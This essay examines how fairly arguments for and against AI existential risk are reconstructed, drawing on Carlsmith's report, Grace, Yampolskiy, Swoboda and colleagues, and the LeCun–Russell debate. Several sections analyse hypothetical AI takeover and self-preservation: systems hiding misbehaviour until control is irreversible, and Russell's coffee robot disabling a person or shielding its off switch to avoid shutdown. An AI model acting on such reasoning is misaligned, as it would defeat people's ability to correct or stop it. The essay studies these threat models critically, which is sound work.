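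Afterwards the students had three minutes to list whatever came to mind about one conclusion on each issue. On those five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion listed at least twice as many objections as supporting points. Students who agreed tended to list more support than objections, but by a much smaller margin. An argument with one premise always has a gap, and someone busy collecting objections is unlikely to fill it. Still, most of the imbalance here seems to come from people attacking what they dislike rather than improving what they like. Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but none of these experimenters tested it directly. It also has exceptions, since Grace repaired arguments against a view held in her own community. MacCoun adds that biases of this kind are often small, and that biased assimilation is hard to reproduce among people with moderate opinions.

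It can also be reasonable to work harder at repairing one side's arguments. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof will try harder to fix it if the theorem is probably true, because a fix is more likely to exist. Similarly, someone with good grounds for thinking that AI is dangerous can reasonably expect that a clumsy argument for the danger has a better version somewhere. But they can't count that better version as independent confirmation if they searched for it so long only because of what they already believed. Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar point about the students in their study. They thought it forgivable to interpret evidence in light of a belief, but much less so to use the result to strengthen that belief.

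Premise 3 depends on arguments sometimes moving people who dislike them, and later research suggests that they do. The 1979 paper is famous for suggesting otherwise, because students on both sides said they had become more extreme after reading the mixed evidence, but that finding has been largely undermined. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that real polarization does happen after mixed evidence but is uncommon. Guess and Coppock point out that the original experiment had no control group, so it couldn't show what effect the evidence had. When they randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence, people moved toward the evidence whichever side they had started on. Conservatives moved about half a point on a seven-point scale away from believing in deterrence for each contrary study they read, and liberals moved between 0.3 and 0.4 points toward it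 for each supporting study.

Readers who dislike a study's findings rate the study lower, but their views still shift a little toward those findings. If they respond to arguments the same way, uneven charitable reconstruction is more worrying, because repeatedly presenting strong versions of one side's arguments and weak versions of the other's would move readers in both camps toward the first side.

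### Being fair and considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested two instructions meant to reduce bias in how people judge evidence. They reused the death penalty materials with three groups of 40 people, each split evenly between supporters and opponents. One group got no special instructions. They told another to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told the third to ask at each step whether they would have given the same rating "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

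Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, writes that people told to be fair were just as biased as people in the original experiment, whereas those who considered the opposite no longer gave better ratings to studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in another experiment, on how people check their first impressions of someone's personality. Stafford concludes that people are willing to be fair but lack a method. MacCoun is less sure, because a method of thinking might also counteract a bias that comes from wanting a particular answer.

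Later results are weaker. In 2001 Daniel Laughlin tried the instruction again for a doctoral dissertation. It had a statistically significant effect on views about technology in education but not on views about capital punishment. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on a business decision in which people first saw a high score for a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered the average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and made no reliable difference to the rating for service. Considering the opposite is probably a useful habit with modest and uneven effects.

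*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* mentions the possibility that imagining an opposite answer works partly because people split the difference, or become unsure and settle for the middle. If so, the technique would partly be a way of producing equal results. A listener can reduce that danger by asking about one added premise at a time ("Would I allow this if it helped the other side?") and leaving the overall verdict for later.

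### Reasons to treat the sides differently

Someone who worries about AI might say that the stakes justify extra work on the risk argument. If people wrongly dismiss it, everyone could die, whereas if they wrongly accept it, they lose some of the benefits of AI. MacCoun gives a simple formula from decision theory for how sure someone should be before accepting a claim:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

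If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a danger once its probability exceeds 1%, even though it will probably never materialize. MacCoun explains that this imbalance can justify different decisions about whether to accept a claim, but not different judgments of how strongly the same evidence supports it. Someone with a 1% threshold needs to know whether the probability is 0.5% or 5%, and the best skeptical arguments bear directly on that. High stakes are a reason to examine both sides' arguments more carefully. The size of the stakes is partly in dispute, because Gebru would say that a false alarm also gives the industry control of its own regulation.

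Another objection is that skeptics don't have to argue for as much, because refuting any one of the risk argument's five steps defeats it. That is correct if the skeptic only concludes "you haven't shown that AI will disempower humanity". But "AI won't disempower humanity" is a prediction and needs support of its own, since refuting an argument for a danger doesn't show that there is no danger. The first panelist was making a prediction, so she has to get from the claim that we *can* switch a system off to the claim that we *will*.

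Skeptics sometimes say the burden of proof is on those who predict disaster, while worriers say it is on those who want to build the machines. A court settles in advance who has to prove what, how convincingly, and who decides. MacCoun notes that scientific disputes usually have no such agreement, so each observer can set a private standard and nobody can say who won. Being equally charitable doesn't settle the burden of proof, but it does require the listener to specify each side's conclusion before counting premises. The skeptics' denial may then need two premises and the worriers' case six, and that difference is not unfair.

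Many skeptical arguments also appear only in interviews and posts, which give a listener less to work with than a paper does. Restating them therefore involves more guessing, and the result may be more the listener's argument than the speaker's. This is a good reason to be less confident about what the speaker meant, but not to change the rule for what to add. The listener can look for something longer by the same person, ask the person, or label the additions as guesses. It also helps to compare interviews with interviews, as Caplan recommended comparing scholars with scholars. People who fear AI give plenty of interviews too, and Carlsmith's six premises don't show what they manage to say in two minutes on television. When someone on either side gives no reason, it is accurate to report that they gave none.

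The most serious worry is false balance. Aikin and Casey use *bothsiderism* for the mistake of treating the mere existence of a disagreement as evidence that people should compromise, suspend judgment or keep discussing. Casey's example in *Bothsiderism* is a *New York Times* tweet promoting an article on civility. The tweet set Donald Trump's talk of immigrants who want to "infest the country" beside opponents who "respond with rage", as if the two were equally uncivil. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that falsely balanced reports tend to lead their audience into this kind of faulty reasoning. A reader who sees polished arguments for and against AI risk side by side could easily conclude that the truth is somewhere in the middle.

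Applying the same rules when reconstructing both arguments doesn't make them equally good, and one may still fail once someone checks its premises. The truth need not lie between them either. MacCoun observes that in many lawsuits one side is right or the truth falls somewhere between the two, whereas in science everyone may be completely wrong. After repairing both arguments, a writer should still say which premises are well supported and which are not. An argument that has failed a careful hearing doesn't need another every time somebody repeats it, but a critic can't skip the first hearing by calling the other side "deniers", as the headline in *The Nation* did.

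Asking for symmetry can be a way of changing the subject. When the topic is a flaw in LeCun's reasoning, asking "What about all the bad arguments for AI doom?" dodges the criticism without fixing the flaw. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, argue that such questions are sometimes legitimate, because they are really about whether a person has looked at all the evidence. The question is fair if the critic has gone on to conclude that AI is dangerous without examining the case for that.

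Finally, charity should extend to opponents who caricature others. LeCun, for example, calls Amodei "completely deluded", and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify skeptics by the mistakes they supposedly make. The listener is charitable in order to find out whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control, not as a favor to the opponent, and an insult in the next paragraph doesn't change how good an argument is. Other people may also hold the same view without having insulted anyone.

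An exemption from charity for those who were caricatured first would also be hard to limit, because both sides would claim it. MacCoun cites research in which partisans on opposite sides watched the same news coverage and each group thought it favored the other. A rude opponent may well deserve less patience and politeness, and someone who repeatedly misreports facts deserves less trust on factual matters. But neither fault justifies presenting a person's argument as worse than the one they gave.

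### Swapping the conclusions

The 1984 instruction suggests a practical test. A reader imagines that the original argument had led to the opposite conclusion. If the restatement is fair, the reader should still accept the same number and kind of premises that were added to the argument.

With arguments, the swap can't be as exact as it was with the invented studies, where the experimenters could reverse a result and leave everything else alone. Changing a conclusion usually changes which premises are relevant to it. The closest substitute is to build a matching argument for the other side. The steelman of the off-switch remark had two premises about what an AI system needs in order to escape and how it would get it, and two predictions, one about early systems and one about companies and governments. A steelman of the second panelist's remark can use the same kinds:

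1. To end up in charge, AI systems need control of things that people control now, such as money, computers and infrastructure.
2. People will hand these over by degrees, because capable systems manage them well.
3. Systems that would misuse this control will behave well until people can no longer take it back.
4. Companies and governments will keep handing over control despite warnings, because stopping is expensive.
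5. So a permanent loss of control is likely.

Both panelists left most of their premises unstated. In her version of the argument, premise 4 is that companies and governments will shut systems down even when that is expensive. In his, it is that they will keep the systems running because stopping is expensive. Both premises are predictions about how the same people will behave, and neither panelist offered any evidence. A reader who accepts one as a reasonable way to complete the argument but rejects the other as speculation is not being equally charitable.

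The two predictions can't both be right about the same case, and a reader may have excellent reasons for believing one of them. Those reasons are relevant to whether the reconstructed argument succeeds. But a reader who also uses them to decide whether to supply a fourth premise will never see the opposing argument at its strongest, and may mistake the gap they left for a flaw in the argument itself.

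## How much reconstruction each side's arguments have received

Each panelist's argument got one careful rewrite. In the published debate, people have carefully rewritten the risk argument many more times and documented their work well.

### Numbered premises and invited critics

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea into a proper argument with three premises: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will lead to superintelligence. *The Singularity*, an online map of his reasoning, shows two separate arguments for the first premise alone. Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence would arrive within centuries if no "defeating conditions" got in the way. This wording makes his claim hard to refute, but a journal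 gave critics the chance to try by organizing a symposium on the paper. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 contributions. His core argument ends once superintelligence exists, so it supports step 1 of the risk argument and leaves open whether people could control the result.

Carlsmith's report covers the whole route from building advanced AI systems to losing control of them. The report considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that the whole sequence happens by 2070. His employer, Open Philanthropy, asked others to do the same, and twelve of their reviews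 are public, including one by Thorstad. Later, 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, also took part.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
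| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Whole sequence | about 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

(The superforecasters' 1% is their own estimate for the whole sequence. Their six separate figures multiply to about 0.2%.)

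Thorstad thinks such systems are more likely to arrive by 2070 than Carlsmith does. Their biggest disagreement is over premise 3, where Carlsmith's estimate is 400 times Thorstad's. The superforecasters found the first three premises more plausible than Carlsmith did, but doubted that misbehaving systems would do enormous damage or that people would fail to contain it. More evidence that alignment is hard would therefore do little to change their minds, which asking them whether they were worried about AI would not have revealed.

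Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk above 77%. He also worried that dividing an argument into many stages lowers the total probability, which can happen if people hesitate to give any stage a very high number. Carlsmith tried to correct for this in an appendix, using one version with only three premises and others that ask how likely things are to go well. All the versions gave about the same answer, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also acknowledges that the numbers are shaky. Plausible low and high inputs give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%.

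Carlsmith repaired the argument as well as formalizing it. His version does not rely on AI systems maximizing utility or on an intelligence explosion, so objections to those ideas don't apply to it. He set out to answer earlier critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker. He also gave the optimists some of their best arguments. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power and that people have refrained from cloning humans, so a few frightening AI failures might provoke a similar reaction.

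Even critics were helping to improve Carlsmith's argument. Aschenbrenner (2021), who put the risk at 0.5%, filled in a form in *Alignment report reviewer questions* whose instructions say that Carlsmith will see the answers "so that we can improve the next version of the report". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises again, with a table matching them to Carlsmith's, and adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

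### Collecting objections in order to answer them

Researchers have also collected the skeptics' arguments. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, published his first survey of them in 2021, two years before the one he wrote with Ambartsoumean. The 2021 survey lists 35 objections in six groups and gives most of them a short paragraph. The off-switch objection gets two sentences. Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are a crude kind of malevolent AI, which makes it obvious that turning a system off may not be practical. His reply is reasonable for programs that have already spread, but it doesn't address whether people could stop a system before it spreads.

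Yampolskiy complains that some skeptics have rejected only a straw man of the risk argument, but he is less careful with their arguments. He calls some of them "so weak they are not worth describing" and lists them by name because the names "hint at their quality". One is the argument from emus, which comes from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer. He recalled that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out the emus and lost. Cegłowski was joking, but he was also making the point that being much cleverer and better armed than your opponent does not guarantee that you win. Grace makes the same point at length, observing that elephants do not rule gnats and that the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world. Her version is easier to take seriously, but a charitable reader could have worked out most of it from Cegłowski's example.

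The 2021 survey also describes skepticism as a problem to solve. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus and compares it to climate change denial. A section on "countermeasures" relays suggestions such as making people's reputations suffer for spreading misinformation about superintelligence. He calls the skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and concedes that doubt about future superintelligence should be called skepticism rather than denial, since the evidence there is weaker. But he also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Yet Thorstad, Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, another of the invited reviewers, all reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 0.5% or lower.

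In the 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy group objections under headings like "Crux of Time Illusion". One objection comes from Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios involve a long chain of if-then steps, and that a failure at any step "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that he is wrong because AI is already harmful and gets more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated. This doesn't address his point about how probabilities combine. Carlsmith's table is the careful version of that point. He rates most of his premises as more likely than not, but their combined probability is only 5%. Shermer did overstate the point because, as Carlsmith notes, a catastrophe could still happen in another way if one of the premises were false.

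Bengio is a more patient critic. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) answers 13 groups of people, each introduced with a phrase like "For those who think that AGI and ASI will be kind to us". (AGI is AI at roughly human level, and ASI is superintelligence.) He concedes that the systems of the time reasoned and planned less well than people. Some of his replies address the exact objection. For example, some people compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even the tiniest probability count. He answers that the probability isn't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance.

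But he mentions his debates with LeCun and then replies to views without saying who holds them, so a reader can't check whether anyone stated them better. He also finds that many of the "no worry" arguments are really intuitions, and he wants very strong evidence before anybody concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That is a fair demand of anyone who draws that conclusion, but the superforecasters didn't draw it, since they put the risk at 1%.

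### Philosophers and insiders

Philosophers have attacked the risk argument more rigorously than most public critics have. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, a system needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the word means the same thing in both premises, at least one of them is false.

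A defender can reply that thinking about a goal doesn't mean giving it up. In Carlsmith's example, programmers have told an AI to try to lose at chess, and making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win. The disagreement is over whether a system that understands its goals well enough to outwit people would also be moved to change them.

Müller and Cannon's reconstruction needs the same scrutiny as anyone else's. Their two premises leave out instrumental convergence and the practical difficulty of alignment, on which Carlsmith's version largely depends. They did seek out the people most likely to object. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, they presented the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI, and asked what they had missed. Still, their paper reconstructs the *worriers'* argument. They conclude that it fails, but they don't argue that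 things will go well, and they add that AI without general intelligence could still do very significant damage.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne come closer in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from the claims that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Then they list four ways people might survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful;
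- people ban the research;
- powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

This list shows where many skeptical arguments could turn out to be correct, which neither of Yampolskiy's surveys does. It also makes confident skepticism look demanding. Someone who gives each of the four stories an even chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, is left with a 1 in 16 chance of destruction. To get below 1%, they would need to give each story a chance of nearly 70%.

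Grace went furthest in building the opposing case, although she takes the danger seriously. She raises 16 counterarguments, and after nearly all of them she describes what the world might look like if that one mattered, which gives people something to compare with later events. In one of these worlds, which she described in 2022, companies mostly want programs that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, and have little use for agents. This counterargument seems less promising now that the strongest systems work as agents. In another, AI systems pursue goals such as maximizing Amazon's market share, people buy far too much from Amazon, and murdering everyone never looks like the best plan. That possibility remains open. Grace says that she wants romance in her life and that ruling the universe would probably help, but the effort required makes the idea laughable. Whether it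 would be easy enough for an AI to be worthwhile is a quantitative question that she doesn't think anyone has answered.

Some of Grace's best material concerns where human power comes from. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because of what other people discovered and because he can trade with them. Grace argues that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann helping. She immediately adds that AI systems may be very good at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating, which would make them more dangerous than a comparison of individuals would suggest.

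Grace's last counterargument replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the risk argument. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things no individual can, so the same reasoning seems to show that they will destroy the world. Grace expects defenders to reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along, and says the risk argument then needs a premise about how AI differs from a corporation. Her parallel shows that the argument as stated is incomplete, but doesn't refute it.

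Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would find such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She quotes no skeptics and says she hadn't yet read other people's arguments. Her counterarguments are therefore steelmen, and LeCun or Mitchell might reject many of them.

### Three popular objections in numbered form

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that the skeptics' case had received little academic attention, so they picked three popular objections that critics had made in public, wrote out premises for each and tested them. They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attribute the premises to no particular person. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. His affiliation doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong,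 but it is relevant, mainly because the paper uses that letter, and the companies' failure to go along with it, as evidence against one of the three objections.

**The Distraction Argument**

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets AI companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to focus on AI that doesn't exist yet.
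2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find the argument "largely unsupported". ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

This reconstruction is harder on the critics than it needs to be. Premise 2 applies only if all four effects occur, but a critic would need only one of them to cause some distraction. Swoboda and colleagues also reject a stronger claim than the conclusion they wrote for the critics. They grant that there could be *some* distraction "in principle and in practice" and deny only that it must be *significant*, a word that doesn't appear in that conclusion.

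**The Argument from Human Frailty**

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in a way they already have reason to pursue, scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own.
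5. So they need few resources of their own.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt premise 1 because several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If a defender counts that as frailty too, every technological disaster involves frailty and the premise is uninformative. They also reject premise 4, because finding out which frailties matter might require studying takeover scenarios. They still credit the argument with the "important truth" that many serious risks from AI come from familiar human failings.

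Premise 1 is again stronger than what the critics said. The experts whose comments inspired it mostly said that misuse, hype and bad decisions are more pressing than a power-hungry machine. That doesn't require frailty to be behind *every* possible catastrophe. A better version would be that most of the danger comes through ordinary human failings, so most additional funding should go to reducing them. The example of the research groups wouldn't refute this version. Testing it would require evidence about where the danger lies, and someone who agreed with Carlsmith's estimates could still reject it.

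**The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument**

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it at all, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether the economy becomes fully automated, whether it gets access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether people can still shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
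4. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is the most promising, but they doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. They note that no major AI company joined the pause, even though the profits at stake were still limited. This is a good objection because it uses evidence about how companies behave. But it counts against a prediction that people *will* intervene, and the conclusion Swoboda and colleagues wrote is only that people *can*.

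They dismiss the later checkpoints by appealing to the definition of a superintelligence, which would be far better than people at planning, persuading and hacking. They conclude that it would find resources without human help, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone could turn it off.

This is a strong reply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't just notice the danger and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.) It works less well against Blake Richards and three co-authors, who made the checkpoint argument in more detail in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argue that AI needs people to supply energy, make chips and build data centers, and that a superintelligence would know this and try to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make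 their oxygen. Superintelligence is defined by how well a system thinks, so a system could qualify without having power stations or chip factories. The methods in the reply, making money on financial markets and manipulating public opinion, all get resources from people, so a system that had mastered them would still need people to stay alive and keep working.

However, a system can depend on people and still control them, as a farmer does with cows. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to use human labor, and none of them requires robots. So Richards and his co-authors have a good argument against an early extinction, and a much weaker one against people losing power while remaining useful. Swoboda and colleagues couldn't easily make this reply, because they had counted only extinction as an existential risk. The dependence could also end. Richards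 and his co-authors answer that full automation is far off and that people can reconsider at each milestone, which brings the dispute back to whether people would reconsider.

A defender can use the reply from definition against any practical limit a skeptic mentions, by saying that a true superintelligence would get around it. But that doesn't answer a skeptic who doubts that anything so capable will arrive before people have dealt with many weaker systems. A fairer test would be to estimate how likely people are to fail at each checkpoint, given that they failed at the earlier ones, as Carlsmith did for the other side. The failures would probably be correlated, since a society that ignored one warning might well ignore the next, but people would still have a number to argue about.

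### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction claim is the easiest of the three to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large reduction in concern.

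Other evidence points the same way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement. If those campaigns struggle to hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from other issues. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organizations were still receiving funding.

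The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Its author also objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" and infers that any bias she had was against the result she found, which is a fair reason to trust it. But the conclusion goes too far, because the experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading a headline. Gebru's complaint is about lobbying and regulation, and a legislature can neglect a problem that voters still care about. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

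Economists would call the better version of the complaint an argument about *opportunity cost*, meaning the value of whatever else one could have done with the same resources:

1. Legislators' time, research money and expert staff are limited.
2. Some of what now goes to existential risk would otherwise go to present harms.
3. It would do more good there.
4. So some of it should move.

This version doesn't assume that executives are scheming or that the public is forgetful. The example of Governor Newsom doesn't refute it, since a bill takes up a legislature's time even if the governor vetoes it. The survey experiments are barely relevant to it. Better evidence would come from budgets, committee schedules and the careers of researchers who could have worked on either problem.

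Premise 2 could still be false. Some measures address both present harms and extinction risk, and Bengio argues that people worried about either should unite, because both groups want governments to regulate. Some of the money spent on extinction risk would also never have gone to present harms, since a donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research.

Premise 3 is the crux, and it makes the argument depend on how likely extinction is, the dispute it seemed to avoid. Moving resources away from extinction risk looks reckless if the chance of extinction is 10%, but most people would do it immediately if the chance is Thorstad's 0.00002%. Bengio saw this connection. When people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe, he answered that he would understand the request if they had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. But they would only need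 to show that its probability is low enough, and give some evidence that the money would achieve more elsewhere.

### What would count against the imbalance

Critics of the AI risk argument have had a wide audience. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later an article in *The Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to the editorial, quotes both. It also notes that the subject had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, so people worried about the risk had an audience too. Still, an editorial in *Nature* probably reaches far more people than a report with six numbered premises and 184 footnotes.

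Publicity is different from reconstruction, however, and may even reduce the demand for it. A critic who can get an objection into a major newspaper in a few hundred words has little reason to spend a year finding its missing premises. A critic who thinks talk of extinction serves the AI companies has another reason not to add to it. Some of the imbalance may therefore be the skeptics' own choice. Funding also matters, since Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, organized the reviews and later paid for the superforecasters.

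The imbalance is also smaller than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. They mention Müller and Cannon as an exception to the general neglect, but cite only a blog post by Thorstad, who has also written academic papers such as the one on power-seeking theorems. They also don't count skeptics' contributions to the other side's project. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel questions the comparison between training an AI and human evolution, and suggests that developers may find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Open Philanthropy collected that argument, like Thorstad's 0.1%, to help Carlsmith improve his own.

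## LeCun's argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

LeCun defended his own case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published in September 2019 on a blog network run by *Scientific American*. When LeCun posted it on Facebook, critics including Bengio and Stuart Russell replied in the comments. Russell, a computer scientist, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and worries about losing control of AI. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange, a rare case of a leading skeptic and his critics answering each other point by point.

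Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our own violent primate past, but they don't always. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, while the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

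1. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't give it any.
2. Animals have an instinct to survive, and sometimes to dominate, because natural selection put it there.
3. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they have only the goals that people give them.
4. People won't give them the goal of dominating humanity.
5. So AI systems won't try to dominate humanity.

Both sides accept premise 1, which is close to the orthogonality thesis that many people who fear AI use in their own arguments. They object that premises 3 and 4 could both be true and the conclusion still false, because a system might seek power as a *means* to a harmless goal that people gave it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to what the researcher Steve Omohundro called "basic AI drives".

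Elliot Olds objected in a comment under LeCun's post that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it making money. He added that he had never seen LeCun address the point.

### Russell's coffee robot

Russell then reduced the objection to a simple case, a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off on the way, and it has a button that disables that person. Russell said the robot will press the button however small the chance of being switched off, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

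The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be the probability that the person switches it off first, and let *c* be a penalty for disabling the person. Its average reward is then:

- 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone;
- 1 − *c* if it disables the person.

The robot presses the button whenever *q* is greater than the penalty *c*. Russell's version has no penalty, so *c* is 0. If *q* is 0.01, the robot earns 0.99 by leaving the person alone and 1 by pressing the button, so it presses. If the designers set *c* at 10, pressing earns it −9, so it leaves the person alone.

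Zador questioned whether disabling people is the best solution, since unless the robot is all-powerful, people may retaliate or may already have built "protector robots" to stop it. If *r* is the probability that retaliation keeps the robot from getting the coffee, pressing the button has an expected reward of 1 − *r* − *c*, and the robot presses it only if *q* is greater than *r* + *c*. Even with no penalty, a 5% chance of retaliation would deter a robot that faces a 1% chance of shutdown.

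Russell complained that Zador had changed the problem, as if someone had said that 2 + 2 isn't 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about the problem he had set, but Zador was also right that the result depends on the problem's details, and a real robot would have to take retaliation into account.

Zador also argued that if the robot *is* all-powerful, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this to be reassuring, but Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. In the model, if the penalty for disabling a person is 10 but there is no penalty for force fields, the robot can earn 1 by protecting its switch and 0.99 by doing nothing. The penalty rules out one way of avoiding shutdown without removing the robot's reason to avoid it.

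Russell compared this to what economists call externalities, the harms that a factory's accounts leave out. A penalty covers only the harms that someone thought to list. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore leave alone anything whose value is unclear.

### Did LeCun miss the point?

In *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, a *Vanity Fair* article, Dowd (2017) reported LeCun's remark to the BBC that people would not build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell told Dowd that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". On this reading, LeCun thinks a machine can want to survive only if somebody builds in a survival instinct.

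His reply in the thread suggests otherwise. He restated the coffee argument correctly, called it by its usual name and gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective later.
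4. Even a super-intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The first answer makes sense only if the robot has a reason to preserve itself until it delivers the coffee. LeCun also wrote that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people who can design such machines still give them "moronic objectives". He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In the model's terms, he accepts that the robot presses the button when *c* is 0, but denies that anyone would build a powerful robot with *c* at 0.

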